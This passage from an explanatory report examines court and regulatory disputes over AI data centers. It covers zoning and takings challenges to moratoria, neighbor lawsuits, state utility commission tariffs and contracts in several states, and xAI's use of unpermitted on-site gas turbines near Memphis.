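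The board later voted 5–0 to change the site's zoning from I-1 back to A-1. Landry had told the board that the change would not stop the project, according to The Sun Times News. The developer's permission came from the court's judgment, so the township could no longer withdraw it by amending its zoning map.

Lucas thought other communities might have more room to resist, because Saline Township's trouble came largely from having no industrial land. A township that sets aside some usable land for data centers can point to that land in answering an exclusionary zoning claim, and can still refuse a rezoning elsewhere. It has to set the land aside before a developer sues. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan, who helps communities plan for energy projects, similarly told Inside Climate News that communities should decide what they can handle before large projects arrive.

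### Due process and equal protection in Nashville

DC BLOX had also sued Nashville in federal court on August 11, 2026. It asked the judge to declare the city's moratorium and new zoning rules unlawful, block their enforcement and award damages. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes similar constitutional claims by other developers across the country, who accuse cities and counties of aiming moratoria at them. In one such case, a cryptocurrency mining company is suing over a ban in Hawkins, Tennessee.

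The Fourteenth Amendment forbids state and local governments to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, so a developer making a due process claim must identify the property it lost. Land counts, but the developer has usually lost permission to build, and it must show that it was entitled to that permission. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a benefit counts as property only if a person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and that wanting or expecting it is not enough.

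A developer seeking a rezoning rarely has a claim of entitlement to it, because officials are free to refuse. A developer does have such a claim if it holds a vested right or if its plans meet every fixed standard for a ministerial approval. Once it has shown an entitlement, it can argue that officials took it away without fair notice and a hearing, or that they acted so arbitrarily that no hearing could have cured the fault.

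To win an equal protection claim, a developer must show that officials treated it worse than similar applicants. Courts don't give data center companies special protection as a group, so the government usually needs only a rational reason for the difference. A single owner can bring this claim, as in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). The village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in exchange for a water connection, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court allowed her suit to proceed because she had alleged that the village singled her out for no rational reason.

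DC BLOX's case for unequal treatment rests partly on officials' public comments. Its complaint cites Johnston and the mayor, Freddie O'Connell, and alleges that the council used "every tool" and "every avenue" to stop this one project, according to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*. The company also says the city treated another pending data center application differently, as Techstrong.it reports. Public comments like these help a plaintiff, but they may not be enough. Councils often discover a gap in their zoning because someone proposes a project that the existing rules don't address, and a judge could easily find it rational to treat a site beside a zoo differently from most others.

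In October the judge denied DC BLOX's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the city's rules during the case. The judge also dismissed much or all of the suit. One reason, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, was that the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting.

Accounts differ on how much of the case survived. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, reported that the court had "largely dismissed" it, while Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, counted three of the nine claims as dismissed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so DC BLOX could file again, and the judge gave it 21 days to explain its claims more clearly. The court scheduled another hearing for December 1.

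The zoning board's decision two days after that date makes the federal case harder for DC BLOX to win. The company's most obvious entitlement was a vested right under Tennessee law, and the board found that it had no such right. If the chancery court reverses the board, the due process claim becomes much stronger.

### When a moratorium is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A city that wants the land itself can use eminent domain and pay the owner, as Nashville's mayor has begun trying to do with the DC BLOX site. A moratorium leaves the owner with the land but stops a profitable use of it. Since the 1920s the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can go far enough to amount to a taking.

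The usual test for a taking comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), and owners seldom win under it. The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court weighed how much the refusal cost the owner, how far it upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. It found no taking because the owner could keep using the terminal as before and earn a reasonable return, and the city had not physically invaded the property.

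A stricter rule applies to regulations that leave land with no economic use. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), such a regulation is nearly always a taking, whatever the government's reasons. Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried to apply that rule to a temporary halt. A regional agency had stopped virtually all building on their land for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The landowners argued that their land had been worthless during the halt and that the agency owed them compensation for that period.

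In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking and that courts must judge each one under *Penn Central*. The majority said a court must consider the property over its whole life and cannot treat the months of the moratorium as a separate piece of property that the government took entirely. Land keeps its value during a temporary halt because the owner will be able to build later. The majority also worried that automatic liability would make officials rush their planning or abandon it.

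The Court did suggest that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism. The typical moratorium lasts just under a year, but DeKalb County's will have lasted about 20 months by the end of March 2027. A company in Shadowbox's position could point to that length, the $37 million and the county's written assurances, all of which count in its favor under *Penn Central*. The county could reply that the company can still use industrial land near Atlanta for many other things. That would probably be the stronger argument, because a data center may be by far the most profitable use of a site without being the only one.

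An open-ended moratorium is easier to challenge. In August 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for states including Tennessee and Michigan, revived a landowner's suit in another Nashville dispute, which did not involve a data center. The city had refused since 2022 to process the owner's building permit application while it studied infrastructure plans for the area. A trial judge had dismissed the owner's takings and due process claims as premature because the city had not finally decided what the owner could build.

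The appeals court held that the indefinite hold was a final decision, according to the State Bar of Michigan's case summary, *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metropolitan Gov't of Nashville* (2026). The judges wrote that the city had made "a property-use decision" and had not merely delayed one. They did not decide whether the owner should win, but the ruling means that a city cannot keep such claims out of court by declining to decide. A six-month pause with a fixed end date, like the one DC BLOX faced, is much less vulnerable to such a challenge. A county that keeps renewing a short pause is somewhere in between.

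### When neighbors sue

Neighbors who sue over a data center's approval must first establish standing, a legal right to bring the case. They then usually argue that officials skipped a legally required step, such as a public notice or an environmental study. They cannot win by showing that the data center will be noisy or ugly.

In Taylor, Texas, a court agreed with a developer that several residents could not sue to stop a data center near their homes, the Taylor Press reported. The residents argued that people on adjoining land have an interest in how it is used. But their land did not touch the developer's, because the city's economic development corporation still owned a strip 500 to 600 feet wide between their homes and the site. A developer elsewhere might get the same protection by leaving a strip of land under separate ownership, though many states also let people sue if they live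 close enough to suffer particular harm.

The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia is the largest project whose approval neighbors have overturned in court. The plan covered about 2,100 acres next to the Manassas National Battlefield Park, and the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, called it the world's largest data center complex. The opponents lost at first. In 2023 a judge dismissed a suit by the Oak Valley Homeowners Association (InsideNoVa, *Judge dismisses second Gainesville group's suit seeking to block Digital Gateway*, 2023). The county's supervisors approved the rezonings that December after an all-night hearing. The Trust then sued over the votes, and a judge dismissed its case too.

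A later suit succeeded in August 2025, when a judge of the county's circuit court declared the rezonings void because the county had not properly advertised the December 2023 hearing in newspapers. The judge did not rule on whether the land was suitable for data centers. The county and the developers appealed. A void rezoning never had legal effect, so the developers could not proceed while the county corrected the error, and they had no valid approval on which to base a vested right.

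Neighbors can sometimes halt a project without getting its approval struck down, as in Pine Island, Minnesota, where a court order halted a Google site. Such an order matters most if it comes early, because judges are reluctant to order the demolition of a finished building. To get a halt before trial, opponents generally have to show that they are likely to win and that construction would cause harm that money could not repair. Courts may also require them to post a bond to cover the developer's losses if the halt turns out to be a mistake, and few residents could afford one for a project worth billions.

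In California, opponents can use the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires environmental review when officials have discretion over a project. Purely ministerial approvals, which involve no such discretion, are exempt, so a developer who needs only those can avoid the review. In Imperial County, the dispute was over a lot merger, which combines neighboring parcels into one but does not itself involve construction. In September 2026, a judge ruled that the merger required environmental review of the whole data center project.

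Courts rule this way because officials may not divide a project into small pieces and then find that each piece does no harm. As a result, one minor discretionary approval can bring the entire campus under review, including parts that would otherwise need no discretionary permission. The county can still approve the project after studying its effects, but the study takes time, and opponents can challenge it too.

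Imperial County also lost when it tried to pause development through an emergency moratorium, which skips the usual hearings. In a separate ruling, a judge found that the county had no evidence of the immediate threat that California requires for such a moratorium. A California appeals court had held in 1999 that processing a development application is not such a threat, because nothing can be built until officials approve it. A county that wants to skip the hearings therefore needs evidence that harm is close, such as approvals about to be issued, rather than general worry about data centers.

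### Remedies and the cost of a case

Developers and neighbors who win in court get different remedies. Neighbors can have an approval canceled or construction stopped, but they rarely receive money, and officials can often fix the legal error by advertising the hearing again or completing a missing study. A developer can ask the court to strike down a moratorium or, if it has a vested right, to order officials to issue the permit. If it proves a constitutional violation, federal civil rights law also lets it recover damages and lawyers' fees from the local government.

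A court order against a moratorium may do little for the challenger on its own, because officials can still refuse a rezoning, as in Logan County. Hill County's quick retreat suggests that the threat of damages is more useful.

In Saline Township, the plaintiffs' lawyer warned that they might add a claim for money. Lucas told residents about this and mentioned a township in northern Michigan that a court had recently ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, an outcome he called "rare, but it's not impossible". A judgment of that size would be about $22,000 per resident of Saline Township. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township's lawyers had frightened the board with this figure. He said the board should have demanded much more from the developer or refused to settle. The settlement's one-time payments total $14 million, about 0.2 percent of the project's $7 billion cost.

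James Marion, the township's supervisor, cast the board's only vote against settling. "If we lose in court, we'll cross that bridge when we come to it," he told Inside Climate News. The board's lawyers had advised that the case would be difficult to win. Because the board settled before any ruling, nobody knows whether the developer's claim was as strong as it looked, and the case set no precedent for the next Michigan township that faces a similar claim.

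Starting a lawsuit costs neighbors less than it used to. In New Mexico, Derrick Pacheco sued county officials over Project Jupiter, another Oracle and OpenAI site, alleging that they had issued $165 billion in bonds for it before the planning commission voted on the zoning. He had no lawyer and said he was relying on ChatGPT to coach him through the case. A judge has dismissed his complaint twice, each time allowing him to refile, according to KANW (2026).

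Even a weak lawsuit can delay a project, and a developer with loan payments due and a customer waiting may value the lost time more than the land. In Statesboro, Georgia, opponents sued to reverse the city's August 2026 rezoning of 27 acres for a data center. The developers still needed a special permit, and the city attorney said the lawsuit had frozen action on it, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Action on data center special permit frozen by lawsuit, says city attorney*. No judge had yet ruled on the rezoning.

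## Can a utility commission refuse the power?

State utility commissions regulate electric utilities' rates, contracts and investments. They can seldom stop a utility from serving a data center whose owner will pay the full cost, but they have much more power over the terms. They can approve a price that drives some developers away, attach conditions to a contract, or refuse to let the utility build a power plant that the data center needs. Their hearings can also take a year or more. No commission appears to have refused a data center electricity outright in 2025 or 2026.

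### What a commission decides

A developer negotiates with the utility, and the utility then asks the commission for approval. For most customers, the commission approves a tariff, a published set of prices and terms for everyone in a class. A large-load tariff covers customers above a set size and usually adds minimum payments, deposits and exit fees. If no tariff fits a customer, the utility can negotiate a special contract and ask the commission to approve it.

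In many states, a utility that is short of generating capacity must also get a certificate of public convenience and necessity from the state commission before it builds a power plant. To get one, it has to show that customers need the plant and that the cost is reasonable. Long transmission lines often need a similar approval. City-owned utilities and cooperatives mostly answer to their own councils and boards, so a developer in their territory may never deal with the state commission.

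Utility commissioners do not decide whether a data center should be built. The Michigan Public Service Commission has authority over electric rates and terms of service, but not over where a data center goes, how it is built or how much water it uses. Residents who object to noise or lost farmland at a commission hearing are usually raising issues the commission cannot decide.

### Why it is easier to set terms than to refuse

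An investor-owned utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, it has a duty to serve everyone there without discrimination.

Wisconsin's regulators explained a consequence of this duty in April 2026, when they rewrote a proposed tariff for We Energies, the state's largest investor-owned utility. According to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026), large data centers would still have received power if the commission had rejected the tariff, but without conditions designed to protect other customers. This gave any commissioner who disliked data centers a good reason to approve the tariff.

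A utility with a duty to serve still cannot deliver more power than its plants and wires can supply. Where capacity is short, a customer may wait years for construction even though nobody has refused the request.

State law generally also requires rates to be "just and reasonable", which the US Supreme Court described in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944) as a balance between the interests of investors and consumers. In practice, commissioners ask what it costs to serve a customer, who should pay, and who bears the loss if the customer leaves. These questions give them many reasons to demand a deposit or a longer contract, but few to turn away a company that accepts both.

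A commission can treat data centers differently from steel mills, but it needs evidence that data centers cost more to serve or carry more risk. Courts review its orders, so it could not easily defend setting prices far above cost in order to keep data centers out.

### AEP Ohio stops connecting data centers

*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief by The Buckeye Institute, reports that AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped agreeing to new data center connections in March 2023 without first getting approval from the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). By its account, the pause lasted 28 months, more than twice as long as a typical county moratorium. The Buckeye Institute is a free-market think tank that opposes both the pause and the tariff that replaced it.

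AEP Ohio's reason was that central Ohio lacked capacity. OK Energy Today's *PSO parent's proposal focuses on financial risk of power-hungry data centers* (2024) reports that the contracts the utility had already signed with data centers would more than double the area's load by 2030 and leave little capacity for anyone else. Data centers in the state would need about 5,000 megawatts by then, compared with a peak demand of about 4,000 megawatts for the whole Columbus metropolitan area.

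On July 9, 2025, PUCO adopted a settlement between AEP Ohio, its own staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. According to the American Public Power Association, the commission told the utility to end its pause as soon as possible and to file a tariff specifically for data centers. New data centers could therefore seek service from AEP Ohio again, but on the tariff's financial terms.

The tariff applies to new data center loads above 25 megawatts. Each month, a customer must pay for up to 85 percent of the capacity it has contracted for, even if it uses less. The law firm Vorys puts the earlier minimum at 65 percent, while AEP has put it at 60 percent. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff* reports that the obligation lasts up to 12 years. Developers must also pay for an engineering study, post more collateral, and pay a fee if they leave early.

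### The minimum charge for a one-gigawatt customer

Suppose a customer contracts for one gigawatt (1,000,000 kilowatts) and the demand charge, the part of the bill based on capacity rather than energy used, is $10 per kilowatt per month. The $10 is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, and AEP Ohio's actual price may differ.

With an 85 percent minimum, the customer pays for at least 850,000 kilowatts. That comes to $8.5 million a month, or $102 million a year, even if the building is empty. Over 12 years it would be about $1.2 billion, ignoring any allowance for the start-up period. With a 65 percent minimum, the customer would pay at least $78 million a year.

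If the campus draws only 500 megawatts, it still pays for 850, so each kilowatt it uses costs $17 instead of $10. If it draws 950 megawatts, which is above the minimum, it pays for 950.

The tariff is much harder on uncertain projects than on large ones. A company that runs its chips day and night to train models may well stay near or above the minimum. Even for an empty building, $102 million a year is only about 2 percent of what the Saline Township campus in Michigan costs per gigawatt ($7 billion for roughly 1.4 gigawatts). But a speculator with an option on farmland and no tenant is unlikely to find a lender to back a promise to pay $102 million a year for power that nobody has agreed to use.

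### How much of the demand was speculative?

During the pause, AEP Ohio had inquiries from 50 customers for 30 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. When the new tariff required developers to request a formal study, the total fell to about 13 gigawatts at 36 sites. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* cites a letter from the utility to PUCO reporting that developers had signed contracts for 5.642 gigawatts by February 2026. Each step cut the total by about 57 percent.

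AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. This is probably true of most of the first 17 gigawatts. An inquiry didn't commit a developer to anything, so one company could ask several utilities about the same campus, and rival developers could ask about the same tenant. A study fee is tiny compared with the cost of a gigawatt campus, so a developer unwilling to pay it was probably not close to building.

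The next 7.4 gigawatts are harder to judge. Their developers paid for a study but declined to sign after seeing the utility's plan for serving them. Some may never have had a tenant. Others may have had a real project but found a better price or an earlier date elsewhere, in which case the tariff moved the campus. Counting signed contracts in one utility's territory does not distinguish between these cases, and it leaves out any serious developer who gave up on central Ohio during the 28-month pause.

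AEP's totals also call for some caution. Its slides for the grid operator PJM put the Ohio queue at 38 gigawatts in September 2025, not 30 (AEP, 2025). PUCO's staff later found that the company had counted some data center growth twice in a forecast it used to set transmission rates, according to Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts*. More than half of the original 30 gigawatts was probably speculative, but the evidence doesn't support an exact share. The remaining 5.6 gigawatts still exceed the peak demand of metropolitan Columbus.

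Technology companies and manufacturers had proposed milder terms, with lower minimum bills and easier exits. Their plan would have covered all energy-intensive customers above 50 megawatts, not only data centers, according to News From The States. PUCO rejected it and found that data centers bring "industry-wide risks that are not present with other types of customers", in a passage quoted by EPRI, an electricity research institute.

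That finding is now before the Ohio Supreme Court. Scioto Post reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have appealed. The state's manufacturers have also appealed, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) calls the tariff discriminatory. If they win because data centers are not different enough to justify their own class, PUCO could presumably apply similar terms to every large customer, including manufacturers.

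### Louisiana approves gas plants for Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in rural northeastern Louisiana needed new power plants as well as a contract, so regulators there had more to refuse. Meta intends the site to support its most powerful AI models, and it may draw up to 5 gigawatts at full capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center* (2025). The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts. The Lens reported that the plants would cost $3.2 billion and a new transmission line another $550 million.

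An administrative law judge ordinarily hears the evidence in a case like this and recommends a decision. On August 20, 2025, the commissioners instead used a procedural rule, Rule 57, to take up the case themselves, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *August 20 2025 Minutes* (2025). They then approved a settlement 4 to 1. The judge had not yet made a recommendation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025).

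Environmental and consumer groups opposed the plan, as did industrial groups, whose members also buy power from Entergy. One opponent, the Union of Concerned Scientists, called Entergy's agreement with Meta opaque. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) explains that Entergy had decided to build the plants itself because Meta needed power quickly.

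The main protection for other customers is Meta's contract, under which the company's payments should cover the cost of the plants for 15 years. Gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. If Meta leaves when the contract ends, Entergy will have to find another buyer for more than two gigawatts of power or ask its remaining customers to pay.

Louisiana's constitution lets objectors appeal a commission order to a state district court and from there directly to the state supreme court. It is not clear whether any objectors appealed. Meta had already begun building when the commissioners voted, which would have made it awkward to refuse. But the three plants can supply less than half of the 5 gigawatts that Hyperion may eventually use. Unless the rest comes from existing capacity, Entergy will have to return to the commission for approval to add more.

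### Michigan approves the Saline Township contracts

After the zoning settlement, Oracle and OpenAI could use the land in Saline Township for their campus, but they still needed power. DTE Electric, the local utility, asked the commission to approve two special contracts to supply 1,383 megawatts to Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. DTE planned to serve the site from existing capacity and use new batteries, paid for by the customer, at times of peak demand, a spokesperson told Heatmap. The plan required no new power plant, so the commission could reject only the contracts.

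DTE asked for approval *ex parte*, which in Michigan means without a contested case, the trial-like proceeding in which other parties can demand documents and question witnesses. State law allows *ex parte* approval for changes that will not raise customers' costs. The commission approved the contracts on December 18, 2025, after 48 days, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval of DTE's Oracle Data Center*. By comparison, We Energies' tariff in Wisconsin took more than a year.

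The approval came with conditions, which DTE had 30 days to accept. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures. If a shortage forces it to cut customers off, it must reduce or interrupt the data center's supply before anyone else's, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025).

Residents and some lawmakers had asked for a contested case. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that they worried about higher bills, reliability, the state's climate law, and who would pay if the data center closed or used less power than expected. Parts of the contracts were redacted, but Dan Scripps, the commission's chair, said commissioners had read all the redacted material and made sure no costs would fall on other customers.

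The dispute is mostly about whether anyone could know without a hearing that the contracts won't raise other customers' costs. If they cannot, Michigan law does not require a hearing. But such a claim is usually tested by letting opponents examine the figures, and the commission accepted the claim as its reason for not letting them. The condition that DTE absorb unrecovered costs partly addresses this problem, because it moves the risk to the utility's shareholders even if the forecasts are wrong. However, it depends on future commissioners identifying those costs correctly when DTE next asks to raise its rates.

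Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the commission to rehear the case and to reopen it. The commissioners, all appointed by the governor, unanimously refused both requests on March 27, 2026, according to her office's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). In April she and several environmental groups took the case to the Michigan Court of Appeals, where they filed briefs on August 6.

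If Nessel wins, the contracts would probably go back for a full hearing, and the commission could then approve them again on a better record. Her appeal could delay the power or add conditions to it, but is unlikely to block it permanently. In another Michigan case, about a one-gigawatt Google site in Van Buren Township, opponents were able to file briefs on DTE's proposed contracts before any decision, according to Earthjustice's *Michigan's Public Service Commission Grapples with AI Data Center Load*.

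### Texas and Senate Bill 6

In Texas the legislature set many of the terms itself. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more, a threshold that the state's Public Utility Commission may lower. The developer of a one-gigawatt campus, more than 13 times that size, must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, and provide financial security. It must also disclose whether it is seeking power for a substantially similar project elsewhere in the state, which should make it easier to spot duplicate requests like those that may have inflated AEP Ohio's queue.

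The statute also requires large customers that connect after 2025 to have equipment that allows their power to be cut when a shortage forces the grid operator, ERCOT, to disconnect customers. Before a shortage gets that bad, ERCOT can require large customers with enough backup generation to run their generators or reduce their demand.

An emergency cutoff interrupts AI training but does not ban it. Developers save a model's state at intervals so that they can resume after a fault, and a few hours without power should delay them by little more than that. Frequent cutoffs would be expensive, because the chips cost the same whether or not they are running, but a grid with shortages that frequent would already be in serious trouble.

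Senate Bill 6 left many details to the commission, which in March 2026 proposed a non-refundable fee for connecting to the grid and deadlines for projects to start drawing power. In September it dropped the fee and extended the deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Neither the statute nor the rules appear to give the commission a general power to refuse an ordinary grid connection to a customer that meets the conditions.

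### Microsoft and Oracle object to Wisconsin's terms

Wisconsin's tariff for We Energies covers Microsoft's Fairwater campus at Mount Pleasant and the site that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Vantage are building at Port Washington. Both are large enough to be frontier training facilities. We Energies had proposed applying the tariff to customers of 500 megawatts or more and letting data centers pay only 75 percent of the cost of new power plants. Commissioners lowered the threshold to 100 megawatts, required data centers to pay the full cost, and set a minimum term of 15 years.

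Microsoft complained about the contract that We Energies drew up to carry out the decision, not about having to pay. The contract required new power plants for the data center to be in eastern Wisconsin or Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The commissioners had struck out that restriction because it would have limited access to cheaper wind power from farther west.

In June 2026 Microsoft asked the commission to reopen the case and fix this and other errors. The commission declined, and Microsoft signed the contract unchanged on July 16 (Kiefer, 2026, *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision struck down*). We Energies says it will follow the commission's order rather than the contract's wording. Microsoft's campus was already under construction, and the company evidently preferred a flawed 15-year contract to a longer wait.

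The dispute also concerns transmission, over which the state has less control. The American Transmission Company (ATC), whose largest shareholder is We Energies' parent, expects to spend more than $500 million on Mount Pleasant's grid connection. Wisconsin's commission cannot make ATC charge Microsoft for all of it, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) governs transmission rates. The state commission did require We Energies to set a minimum transmission charge for its largest customers. ATC and We Energies then asked FERC to approve a matching agreement between themselves, without consulting Microsoft, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

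On August 21 Microsoft protested to FERC that it could pay some charges twice, that the fee for leaving early could exceed the remaining value of the equipment, and that other customers might still bear some of the cost. It asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge or else reject the plan. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents ratepayers, also protested that the charge would fall short of the real cost. Wisconsin's commission considered the agreements an improvement on past practice but told FERC that they needed more work, Utility Dive reported.

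Under the tariff, a data center company rated below A- must post collateral, so that other customers do not have to pay the debt on a power plant if the company fails. Oracle was rated BBB, partly because it had borrowed heavily to build AI data centers, and the requirement could cost it more than $100 million a year. Oracle sued the commission in June and dropped the case on August 17, according to *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* (Kiefer, 2026). We Energies' chief executive had already told investors that the rule did not threaten the project.

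A procedural decision may delay Port Washington more than the collateral requirement, which Oracle can pay. The site needs 1,300 megawatts in its first phase, and ATC has until December 2027 to connect it. In August the commission made ATC restart its six-month application for the transmission lines and substations because ATC had changed the design after the review began. Kiefer reports that this leaves ATC little time, though the company has not announced a new schedule.

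### North Carolina rejects a power plant

In September 2026 North Carolina's utility commission came closer than any other to refusing power to a data center when it rejected a gas plant proposed by Duke Energy, the state's largest utility. Duke wanted to build the plant, of about 250 megawatts, for roughly half a billion dollars. Its main purpose was to serve a $10 billion, 21-building Amazon data center under construction near Charlotte, according to Skibell (2026), *Citing Trump, GOP regulators reject gas plant for Amazon data center*. Canary Media's *Duke Energy wants to build a new gas plant* calls the rejection a rare step.

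The commission's three Republican members said Duke had not shown how it would keep other customers from paying for the plant. They cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary White House agreement under which technology companies are to cover the cost of powering their data centers. One of the two Democrats was absent, and the other dissented on procedural grounds. The commission also found that Duke had not established to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost*).

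The commission rejected Duke's plant, but Duke still has a duty to serve Amazon's site. It can look for the power elsewhere, or reapply with a plan for recovering the cost from the right customers. For a campus that needs 250 megawatts at times of peak demand, the denial may be only an inconvenience. If Louisiana's commissioners had rejected Entergy's 2,262 megawatts on the same grounds, Entergy would have struggled to supply Hyperion on time, despite its duty to serve.

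Utilities sometimes end a project's claim to power. ComEd, which serves northern Illinois, signed agreements with eight data center projects in late 2025 and has since canceled four of them, according to New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*. One of the four was for a 1.8-gigawatt, $20 billion campus in Joliet that no state commission had voted against. ComEd says the latest cancellations followed the withdrawal of the projects' applications for service. The Joliet developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, says the dispute is about when a security deposit was due. It has sued ComEd and asked FERC to reject the cancellation, Utility Dive reported.

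## Can a developer avoid the utility by generating its own power?

A developer can skip the wait for a utility connection by building a power plant beside its data center, and a few plan to do without the grid. The developer still needs an air permit, a supply of gas and, in some states, approval for the power plant itself. To power its Colossus data centers around Memphis, xAI (now owned by SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI) started dozens of gas turbines without an air permit. A federal court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

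### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most on-site generation runs on natural gas. A gas turbine burns the gas to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The trailer-mounted turbines that xAI used produce 13 to 25 megawatts each. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders like a truck engine, usually produce only a few megawatts each, and start quickly. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit very little smog-forming pollution, which makes an air permit easier to get, but they usually cost more to buy.

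Developers often use this equipment as a bridge, running the data center on its own power until the utility has built the lines. Others keep the generators running afterwards to buy less power from the utility. A site that never connects escapes the utility's queue, minimum charges and exit fees, but it has no backup when its own plant fails. If the plant also feeds the grid, FERC's rules may apply.

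### What the Clean Air Act requires before construction

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA limits the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air. Each state writes a plan for meeting the limits, and once EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's Permit Board issues air permits in that state, working with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), and the Shelby County Health Department issues them in Memphis.

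In an area that meets federal air standards, a plant with turbines like xAI's counts as a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, such as the nitrogen oxides that form smog. A major source needs a preconstruction review, in which the developer has to model how the emissions will spread and show that they won't push the air past the federal limits. The agency then decides which pollution controls are the best available, taking cost into account, and writes emission limits based on them into the permit. The public can comment on the application.

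Smaller plants get a lighter review, but in Mississippi they still need a permit before construction. The state exempts fifteen categories of equipment, including recreational heaters and "mobile sources", according to the *Complaint* (2026) against xAI by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The NAACP points out that no category covers a plant merely because it is temporary.

Pollution controls greatly affect how much an on-site plant emits. The complaint estimates that xAI's first 27 temporary turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. Thirteen of them lacked the catalytic equipment that removes most of this pollution. The permit for xAI's permanent plant on the same site allows 423 tons a year for 1,200 megawatts, about a tenth as much per megawatt.

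A plant emitting at the temporary turbines' rate would become a major source at about 73 megawatts, compared with about 700 megawatts at the permanent plant's rate. A developer that wants a gigawatt from gas turbines will therefore probably face the strictest review even if it installs good controls.

### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI's first data center in the area, Colossus 1, stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in southwest Memphis. According to the NAACP, 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 megawatts were powering it by August 2024. By the end of March 2025 there were 35, with a capacity of 421 megawatts. xAI had no air permit for them.

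The county health department accepted that the turbines were "nonroad engines", a federal category for portable equipment. In July 2025 it issued a permit for a smaller plant of 15 turbines and 247 megawatts, limited to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Opponents appealed, but in December the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6–1 to leave the permit in place, treating the dispute as moot. The board did not decide whether the original turbines had been legal.

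By then xAI was doing the same thing on a larger scale. The complaint alleges that xAI executive Brent Mayo had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1.

### Across the state line in Southaven

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, so Mississippi regulates the emissions. On July 25, 2025, xAI told MDEQ that it planned to install turbines there and believed it could do so without permits. Four days later MDEQ agreed, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left the site within 12 months.

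The first three turbines arrived on August 1. There were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January 2026, and the number kept growing after the NAACP sued in April. Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) cites regulators' emails showing 59 turbines by July. Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports 69 later that month, none with an air permit. If the later units were about as large as the first 27, all 69 would have a combined capacity of roughly 1,260 megawatts. That is close to what Colossus 2's computing hardware draws, though some units were probably spares.

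The 12-month limit applied to each turbine, not the whole site, so xAI could run turbines without permits for longer by bringing in new ones. The Memphis Flyer quotes the company as saying the last temporary turbine will be gone by July 2027, nearly two years after the first arrived.

The state relaxed even the 12-month limit on each turbine. On July 30, 2026, two days before the first turbines reached that limit, it issued an order that let 13 temporary turbines run longer, three of them by up to five months, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. MDEQ explained in the order that supply-chain problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines meant to replace them. SpaceXAI said in a public post that it had shut down 11 temporary turbines by the end of August, according to Bennett (2026), *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven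 facility*.

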